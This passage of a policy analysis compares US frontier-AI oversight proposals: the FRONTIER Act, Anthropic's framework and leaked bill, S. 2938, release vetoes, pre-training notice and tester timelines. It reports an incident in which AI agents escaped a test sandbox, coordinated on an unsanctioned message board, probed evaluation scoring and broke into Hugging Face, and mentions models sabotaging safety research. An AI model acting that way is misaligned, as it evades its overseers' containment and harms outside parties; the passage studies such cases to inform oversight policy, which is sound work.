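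Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. But its law does not explicitly authorise anyone to write detailed rules for them, and Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being undemanding. OpenAI nevertheless regards the three states as a base for federal legislation. Its head of global affairs calls this approach "reverse federalism" in the post *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026).

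### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the main attempt in the House of Representatives to write such duties into federal law. They began with a discussion draft dated 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have moved CAISI out of NIST, given it $100 million a year and put it in charge of a system of private auditors. It would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock expected courts to apply the override to more than the few state laws on frontier safety, and so judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the override.

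On 23 July the sponsors introduced a much shorter bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Obernolte said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it would give developers "clear rules of the road". The new bill drops CAISI's role and would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security run the system instead.

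The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as Biden's executive order, and sorts their developers into tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a frontier model or begun to | None |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
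| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending over three years | The yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier's report at least every six months on whether the company's safety practices are good enough |

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, points out that a company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to fall into the strictest tier. A research venture that spent well over $10 billion but had no revenue yet would fall into the lowest tier. King also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

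The duty at release is the same for every tier. A developer must publish a report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the release date, the intended use, any assessment of catastrophic risk made under the developer's framework, the results of that assessment, and the extent to which the developer used outside testers. It does not have to show that the developer used any. If the developer supplies the model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, it may postpone publication, but it must send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the recipients get the model. Some staged releases to trusted partners would probably qualify for this exception.

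Large developers must also file a yearly statement naming their owners and contacts, and may not deploy a frontier model without one. This requirement resembles a licence, but the House bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a properly completed statement.

The audits are not timed to model releases. A verifier could deliver a report in January, the developer could finish and launch a new model in March, and the next report would not be due until July. The verifier must send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that new abilities have invalidated an earlier favourable finding, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. Neither step requires the developer to delay a launch in the meantime. The verifier must also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with considerable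 risk remaining, a looser standard than the bill's title might suggest.

The system would take time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the bill's enactment to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting a licence. If officials used all 180 days and licensed a verifier the next day, companies could wait about eighteen months after enactment to hire one.

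A developer that failed to publish the release report could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the failure continued. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy association IAPP, compares the same daily penalty in the June draft with state laws that cap total liability at $1 million to $3 million. A four-day violation could therefore cost more than the highest state cap. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which might stop a launch if the report was missing. But a developer that published an accurate report would have complied, even if the report described an alarming model.

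The bill limits state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and this limit has no expiry date. King reads it as applying to new state laws, but the text bars states from adopting "or enforcing" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations", so courts might have to decide whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act can stay in force.

### The Commerce Secretary's emergency power

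The bill lets one official stop a launch, so it only partly belongs among proposals without a veto. In June, Zweifel-Keegan described the discussion draft as giving no agency a veto over releases, but section 8 of the July bill allows the Commerce Secretary to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. "Imminent" means that this risk is "present or impending". Because the definition applies to the risk rather than the harm itself, a Secretary might be able to act long before an attack was close.

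Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Courts could review the final order, but before then they could hear only constitutional challenges. A developer that launched anyway would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

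The Secretary might not learn about the model in time to use this power. The bill doesn't guarantee government testers access before a launch, and the developer can publish its release report on launch day. Large developers would send regular summaries of risks from internal use, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, but either warning could come after the release. By contrast, Executive Order 14409 gives officials a chance to test a model before release but no new power to stop the release.

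The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official used another law to issue an order on that ground. This would limit the kind of improvised action that Bullock criticised in June, though officials might still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

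LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill. As of 9 September, it showed no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act is still pending after the November elections because the present Congress sits until 3 January 2027. If both chambers don't pass it by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

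### How a duty could work without a veto

Critics object that required testing or audits without a veto only document the danger. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could warn that a model would help amateurs make a pathogen, and the developer could legally publish the warning and launch the model the same day. Khan writes that "mandatory" here is closer to "advisory". Supporters reply that a company would face other consequences for ignoring such a warning.

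Publicity is the quickest of these. Business customers might hesitate to buy a model that government scientists had called unsafe, and insurers might charge more to cover it. This works only if the published version contains the warning. Khan objects that OpenAI would let developers redact their own transparency reports to protect security or trade secrets. Khan argues that these grounds could cover almost anything and that the yearly audit would not check the redactions. The FRONTIER Act is stricter because it requires a developer to justify its redactions and send the Under Secretary its unredacted release report.

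A published warning could also help injured people in court, because the company could no longer claim that it had not known of the danger. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" that would excuse developers from responsibility for severe harm. But Khan finds the proposal too vague to apply because it does not establish how careful a developer must be, who may sue, or whether following the rules counts as a defence. A well-written liability law may deter companies, but damages would not undo an engineered epidemic, and the losses could exceed everything the company owned. Khan accepts disclosure and liability as workable for most of OpenAI's framework but considers them weakest for such catastrophes.

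Government purchasing is the easiest of these tools to use because, as Khan notes, agencies could set such conditions without a new law. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to run frontier systems that "have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation". As written, the condition requires only that an evaluation took place, so a model with terrible results could still qualify. The condition would be more useful when a model launches by default because CAISI ran out of time to test it. The developer could then sell the model to the public but not to federal agencies, so a company that wanted government contracts would have a reason to let the testers finish.

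## The case for giving government the power to block a release

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer always has the final say on a launch. Some people in Congress and elsewhere in the industry want a public authority to be able to stop a launch.

The argument for letting government block a release begins with harms that could be severe, hard to reverse and possible soon. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) concentrates on four risks for these reasons: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that the worst biological risks may be harder to manage than hacking, because attackers in biology have a strong advantage over defenders. Nobody can make and distribute a new vaccine in the few days that a software company sometimes needs to repair a flaw.

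The next step in the argument is that a developer with competitors can't be the only judge of its own model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers with risky models might both prefer waiting a month together to launching together, but a developer that waits alone loses customers to the other, so both launch. Companies do sometimes hold back alone. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April and has since delayed training its next model, and OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The argument therefore supports only the modest claim that a government can't count on every developer to hold back every time.

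Finally, officials who get notice but have no power to act on it will, if frightened, use whatever law is available, as they did in June with the export-control order against Anthropic. If that order was de facto licensing, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* also argues, the United States already has a kind of veto, and Congress would be deciding whether to set rules for it.

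### Anthropic's framework and the comparison with aviation

Anthropic published the framework and the essay by Amodei, its chief executive, in June 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint. Until then, Amodei had favoured transparency laws such as California's SB 53. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter California bill of 2024, because legislators could easily have required the wrong things. In his experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, a rigid list of requirements can omit some of the biggest risks and lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that matter little. He changed his position on binding rules because he thought the risks had become clear, above all from Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

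He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers are careless. He favours a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He says a release that fails high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations could do it under government authorisation and inspection.

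The framework covers developers of models that take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A research venture that spends that much but has no revenue would therefore face outside checks, which it could escape under the FRONTIER Act.

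Covered developers would test for the four risks themselves and, within six months of the law's enactment, start engaging an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, then publish a review. A government agency would read all of this and could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluations.
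2. The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the outcome.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job well.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models "as deployed", even with their safeguards.

The third ground addresses short review windows in an unusual way. Anthropic sets no minimum number of days, but a developer could be penalised for giving its evaluator only a weekend. The drawback is that neither side would know in advance how much time was enough.

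The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic lists several possible protections against abuse and leaves lawmakers to choose among them. One would require the agency to sue for any remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, a provisional order could apply first, but it would lapse after a set period, whose length Anthropic doesn't specify, unless a court upheld it. Another would confine the agency to the four grounds, so it couldn't act on its own assessment of a model's risk. Developers could also challenge remedies through expedited court review.

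Anthropic's framework is considerably weaker than aviation regulation. A manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA that a new design is safe before airlines can carry passengers in it. Under the framework, a developer may launch unless the agency finds a violation, and no evaluation has to be finished before a particular launch. The system card, Anthropic's term for a model card, is due only at deployment. Amodei's essay calls for blocking or reversing releases, but the framework is mostly suited to reversing them and deterring later ones.

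### The leaked draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei later said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task.

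The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

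In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Commerce would have to build its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably hear about that harm anyway, because Commerce has to prove the risk, but the wording still favours the developer.

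The draft also departs from the framework it supposedly represents. In June Anthropic worried about "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluators, and suggested licensing evaluators, rating them or assigning them at random. The October draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never allow Commerce to set standards for them. The framework opposed overriding state law without a federal regime at least as strong as its own strongest measures, but the draft would override state laws on frontier AI in exchange for a much weaker regime. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

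### Pauses in training

Amodei (2026) returned to legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and "pacing the frontier". He still considers a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

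Amodei considered two methods for the last principle, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards safer technology. A company that finishes its safeguards early could resume early, but it would gain nothing by finishing early under a fixed limit on computing power.

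He suggested that new legislation could let CAISSI, the renamed CAISI, decide when a pause is warranted. This would be a larger power than any in the June framework, which offered lawmakers a way to stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The power would also go to a small centre with insecure leadership and legal standing.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further. It proposes starting with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, and argues that the government could impose one with little preparation.

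### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department what it requested, which could include the model's weights, code and training data. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

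The bill requires developers to take part in the testing programme before they deploy a model, but it doesn't set a pass mark. A developer that had joined and answered every request could argue that it had complied, even if the results were terrible or the department was still testing. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress within 360 days, so the sponsors seem to have put off setting a pass mark until after the first tests.

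Newer bills go further than S. 2938, and one would require approval before each release. The record in the states is discouraging for such bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could pass a bill, but Stanton (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026) thinks the White House may resist.

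### Four designs compared

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power belongs in this comparison too, although most of that bill concerns audits and disclosure.

| Design | Trigger | Time limit | Burden of proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | One of four listed violations | None for testing; a provisional order lapses after an unspecified period | On the agency, if lawmakers choose court enforcement | Expedited court review |
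| Anthropic's leaked draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from three causes | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | On Commerce, with no deference from the judge | A court rules before any block |
| S. 2938 | Deployment without complying with the federal testing programme | None for testing | On the developer, which must comply before launch | No special procedure |
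| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Imminent catastrophic risk | About 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days, renewable, for a final one | On the Commerce Secretary, who makes the findings | Agency hearing, then court review of the final order |

Suppose testers find a serious danger five days before a launch. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop the launch that week and argue about it afterwards. Under the leaked draft, Commerce would have to prepare a case and win it within five days. Under Anthropic's framework, the outcome would depend on whether lawmakers had adopted provisional orders and extended them to models not yet deployed. S. 2938 might not help if the developer had cooperated with the testers.

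### Objections to a veto

Tests may not be good enough to justify blocking a release. After the June order, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) pointed out that the government and Anthropic had no neutral way to settle whether the model was too dangerous to sell. Anthropic concedes that evaluation is a young discipline and that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. It proposes starting with lighter enforcement and strengthening it as the tests improve.

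The value of a veto depends on how often the tests are right. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in 200 would cause $100 billion of harm and that holding each model for a month costs $200 million. Reviewing all 200 would cost $40 billion. If testers have a 50% chance of recognising and stopping the dangerous model, the reviews prevent $50 billion of harm on average, which is more than they cost. At 30%, they prevent only $30 billion, which is less than they cost. This is why a person can take catastrophic risk seriously and still oppose a veto based on today's tests.

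Of the objections to this power, Anthropic has most reason to take political misuse seriously, given what happened to its own models. The framework would require the agency to treat models of equal ability alike and to ignore anything unrelated to their risks or evaluation record. A lawsuit would also force officials to show a judge their evidence, and Anthropic complained that they had shown barely any in June. But these protections would also slow the government down when the danger is real. Hashim reads the leaked draft as an attempt by the company to protect itself from a capricious administration. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's similar view that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about weak enforcement against everyone. A provisional order with a short expiry date seems the most promising compromise, since officials could act quickly but would soon have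 to justify themselves in court.

Opponents also suspect that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules for its own benefit. A month's delay inconveniences a company with a dozen products but could ruin a company with only one. Anthropic responds by pointing to the revenue and spending threshold, which exempts most start-ups. But the threshold doesn't help a company that has just crossed it and has to compete with firms that already employ large compliance teams.

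Foreign developers could continue while American ones waited. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to agree. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

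The strength of the objection that delay would help China catch up depends on what the government blocks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week pause in training would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. During a six-week hold on a release, the developer would lose sales, but its researchers could keep working on the next model. The objection is therefore stronger against Amodei's November proposal than against a veto over releases.

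A veto faces a free-speech objection in the United States, where courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that publishing a model's weights deserves the same protection. Defenders of a veto can reply that it targets what a model enables people to do, such as making a pathogen, and not any opinion it expresses. The law on AI models is much less settled than the law on books or films.

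Even if a court treated a release as speech, the veto's legality would depend partly on its design. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof, to go to court promptly and to hold back a film only briefly before a judge ruled. Anthropic's court-enforcement option comes fairly close to those conditions. S. 2938 puts the burden on the developer and sets no time limit on testing, so it would be easier to challenge.

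A veto cannot affect weights that are already public, such as those of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The second part of Anthropic's framework addresses this by proposing disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure so that society can withstand attacks "wherever the capability originates". These defences take years to build, and Anthropic wants governments to start now. The same limitation is a reason to let officials block American developers' open models before release, because they could not reverse the release afterwards.

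## The case for notice before training or internal use

Most of the proposals so far count the review window back from a model's planned release date. Some researchers and campaigners think this notice comes too late, because the developer may already have been training and using the model for months. They want governments to know about a model before its training begins, or at the latest when the developer starts using it.

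Biden's Executive Order 14110 briefly required reports at this early stage. Officials could hardly order the training pauses Amodei proposes without knowing which training runs are under way. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

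### Time to prepare

Until recently, governments first heard of a powerful new model from its developer's blog. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, argues that such surprises leave officials rushing to respond and could lead to "overreaction and miscalibrated clampdowns". With months of warning, evaluators could keep staff free for the end of training. Cyber defenders and the police could plan for attacks and criminal misuse, and schools and job centres could prepare for the model's effects on teaching and work.

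Testing centres would probably gain the most from early notice. A centre that knew in January that three companies would finish training at the same time could borrow staff or ask one of them to submit its model earlier.

Early notice does not lengthen the review window, though. Testers can't start on the finished model until the developer has built it, and a developer that gave notice in January could still hand over the model three days before launch.

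### Eight things to report before training

Belfield's proposal builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The companies promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, to be open about how they did it, and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. Belfield lists eight items that a company could share before a frontier training run begins.

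| Item | Use to a government | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Testers can plan their work | Home government; the public too if the benefit outweighs the commercial harm |
| Expected computing power used | Shows whether the run will cross a legal threshold | As above |
| Description of the training data | Biological sequence data, for example, may mean biological abilities | As above |
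| Expected abilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold | Gives warning of new dangers | As above |
| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Shows whether the company is watching for surprises | The public, except for details that would expose weaknesses |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Helps to protect the site and to detect secret training runs | The public, with full details for the government alone if publishing them is risky |
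| Physical, staff and cyber security | Shows where the company needs help against spies and thieves | A general assurance for the public, details for the government |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Lets testers prepare and outsiders judge the plan | The public |

The paper doesn't specify how many days' notice governments should get before training. For the first four items, it says someone must weigh commercial harm against public benefit, but not who.

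Officials can also use several of the items to check the others. In an invented example, a company reports a cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, and a training run of 90 days. That comes to about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the company had declared only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, officials would have good reason to ask what the rest of the cluster was used for.

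The last item matters most for the review window because it includes how many weeks or months testers will have. A company that had publicly promised, before training began, to give testers six weeks would find it awkward to give them only one when a competitor was about to launch.

### Risks before release

A model can cause harm while only its developer has it, so even a government that needed no time to prepare would have reason to want early notice. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for companies, describes developers using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release.

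Internal use can be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use versions of their models that comply with any request, and may let them do things customers' models can't, such as change experimental code or start training runs. An employee could misuse such a model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) add the risks of theft and sabotage in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. A compromised or misaligned model could, for instance, manipulate safety research or poison the training data of its successors.

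Outsiders also see much less of a model during internal use. Once it is public, users, researchers and journalists find faults whether or not the company wants them to. Before then, a government mostly knows what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicines, whose makers must give regulators their trial plans before testing begins.

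Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny of internal systems finds problems. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of the independent AI evaluator METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case of harm from an unreleased model came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with their safeguards reduced. Agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

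METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on this investigation, looking mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's own detection and response. Their investigation therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did, but little evidence of whether OpenAI could have stopped them sooner.

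A notice requirement tied to release would not have covered the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI (2026) described as a research prototype "never intended for public release". Executive Order 14409 has the same gap, because its period of access depends on a planned release to trusted partners.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, in a smaller role. The government already knew about GPT-5.6 from its limited launch in June, but that didn't prevent the incident either, because officials don't learn from a release notice what experiments the developer will later run with the model.

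Other reporting rules also seem not to have covered the incident. A California official told a hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's incident duties may not have applied because they begin once a model is on the market. OpenAI contacted law enforcement and other authorities, but its investigators did not connect its models to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

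### Whether earlier notice would have helped

The first warning sign came 60 days before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. The Next Web reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

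OpenAI started training several research models during May and June. If it had notified officials at the start, it could have told them that the models existed, how much computing power they needed and how it would contain them. It could not have described the behaviour that caused the trouble, because complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. Officials would have needed further reports during training to learn about that behaviour.

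Those reports would have been only as good as the company's understanding of its own models. The people who led the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board, even though another team had seen signs of it in May. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A summary filed at the end of June could have left out the message board because nobody had told its writer.

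The incident is stronger evidence for monitoring and containment than for notice alone. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Early notice would still have been useful if it had led officials to ask in May whether anyone was monitoring the evaluations, because no one was at the time.

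### Objections to early notice

Developers can't fully predict before training what a model will be able to do. Belfield accepts this, which is why the list includes a plan for monitoring the model during training. Most of the other items are plans or facts about equipment, data and staff, which a company can report without predicting the model's abilities. But a government that wants to know whether the next model will help amateurs make a pathogen will get only a forecast, and it shouldn't restrict a model based on a forecast alone.

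Companies also have good commercial reasons to keep early plans secret. A rival that learned the dates of a training run could bring its own launch forward. Charnock and colleagues worry that news that a company was moving computing power to internal research could push competitors to do the same. They suggest giving sensitive details to regulators or auditors first and publishing them after a short delay, or publishing only summaries.

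Confidential notice solves much of this problem but loses part of the benefit, because thousands of schools and job centres cannot plan around a secret date as a testing centre can. A government file on every planned training run would also attract spies, a risk similar to the one the Congressional Research Service warned about for federal records of unreleased models.

Cost is a weaker objection to notice than to the duties that might accompany it, because a company planning a frontier training run already has nearly everything on Belfield's list. Monitoring is more expensive. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation. An AI executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said such rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors.

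The hardest objection to answer is that officials may ignore vague warnings. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California wrote to the governor that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", and he vetoed the bill. They were objecting to a particular law, so this doesn't prove they would have ignored a confidential notice about a particular model. OpenAI's record is more discouraging, because its staff let the evaluation continue despite specific alerts about models they were running. An official with a forecast written before training would have much less information.

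*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a related dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but waiting can leave society exposed. One way to make weak warnings useful is to decide in advance what each will trigger. Since the break-in, OpenAI expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A government could attach milder steps to early notice. For example, if a developer expected its model to cross a cyber threshold, the testing centre would reserve a team and a security agency would inspect the cluster.

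### Three starting points for the clock

Suppose a developer starts training a model on 1 January, its staff begin using it on 1 May, and the developer plans to release it on 1 July. The last row of the table assumes the developer gives notice 30 days before release.

| Clock starts at | Lead time before release | What the developer can report reliably | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 181 days | Schedule, computing power, security and testing plans | Abilities and behaviour are still forecasts |
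| First internal use | 61 days | Early test results, the model's tasks and access, and its safeguards | Harm during training comes too early, and the model keeps changing |
| Planned release | 30 days | Tests of a nearly final model with its safeguards | Models that the company never releases |

Requiring notice when training starts gives governments by far the most time, but only for planning. The rule would also have to define training. The runs that OpenAI began in May and June used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, usually after a much larger first stage of training. A rule that covered only the first stage could have missed those runs.

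First internal use looks like a good compromise, since a working model exists by then and testers can examine it. But it is hard to decide when internal use begins. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development and apply the term only to systems that already do useful work inside the company. Under that definition, OpenAI could have argued that a model under evaluation wasn't yet in internal use, so the notice period might not have started before the break-in. The guide to risk reporting counts safety testing as internal use, which would avoid this problem.

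Internal models also change continuously, so a single report soon goes out of date. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting scores on standard tests after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. At OpenAI, the break-in came only 60 days after the first message between agents, so a report due only every 90 days could have come too late.

A government could ask for a brief summary of a developer's plans before training, test results when internal use begins, and access to the nearly final model before release. It would then get information at about the time the developer could report it reliably. It would still need a separate rule requiring developers to report serious incidents immediately, including those during training and evaluation.

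## Whether the notice periods leave enough time to test and act

The 30-day limit that came out of negotiations over Executive Order 14409 is long enough for experienced testers to run most of their existing tests and report the results to officials. It is probably too short for the developer to then fix a serious weakness and for the testers to check the fix. Government testers have often had a week or less.

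### How long testers have had

Developers often don't publish how long outsiders had access to a model before its launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the periods that system cards and evaluators' reports mention. The writer used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results, so individual entries could be wrong, though most quote the original document. If companies are more willing to disclose long periods than short ones, the usual period is shorter than the list suggests.

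The table draws mostly on that list. The dates for GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the entry for Mythos 5.1 comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The table includes the American and British government centres (CAISI and AISI), METR, Apollo Research (which looks for deception and sabotage by models), SecureBio (which tests for biological risks) and several private red teams, which act as attackers.

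| Model and launch | Testers | Time before launch | Work done and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None | No testing before release |
| GPT-5.6, limited launch 26 June 2026, general launch 9 July | Four private red teams | 23 days before the limited launch, 36 before the general one | Looked for ways around the safeguards; OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch |
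| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days of testing | Biology and biosecurity tests on two unreleased versions |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI; CAISI; Apollo | 3 working days; one week; less than 12 days | Apollo gave no formal assessment because the experiments would have taken too long to develop |
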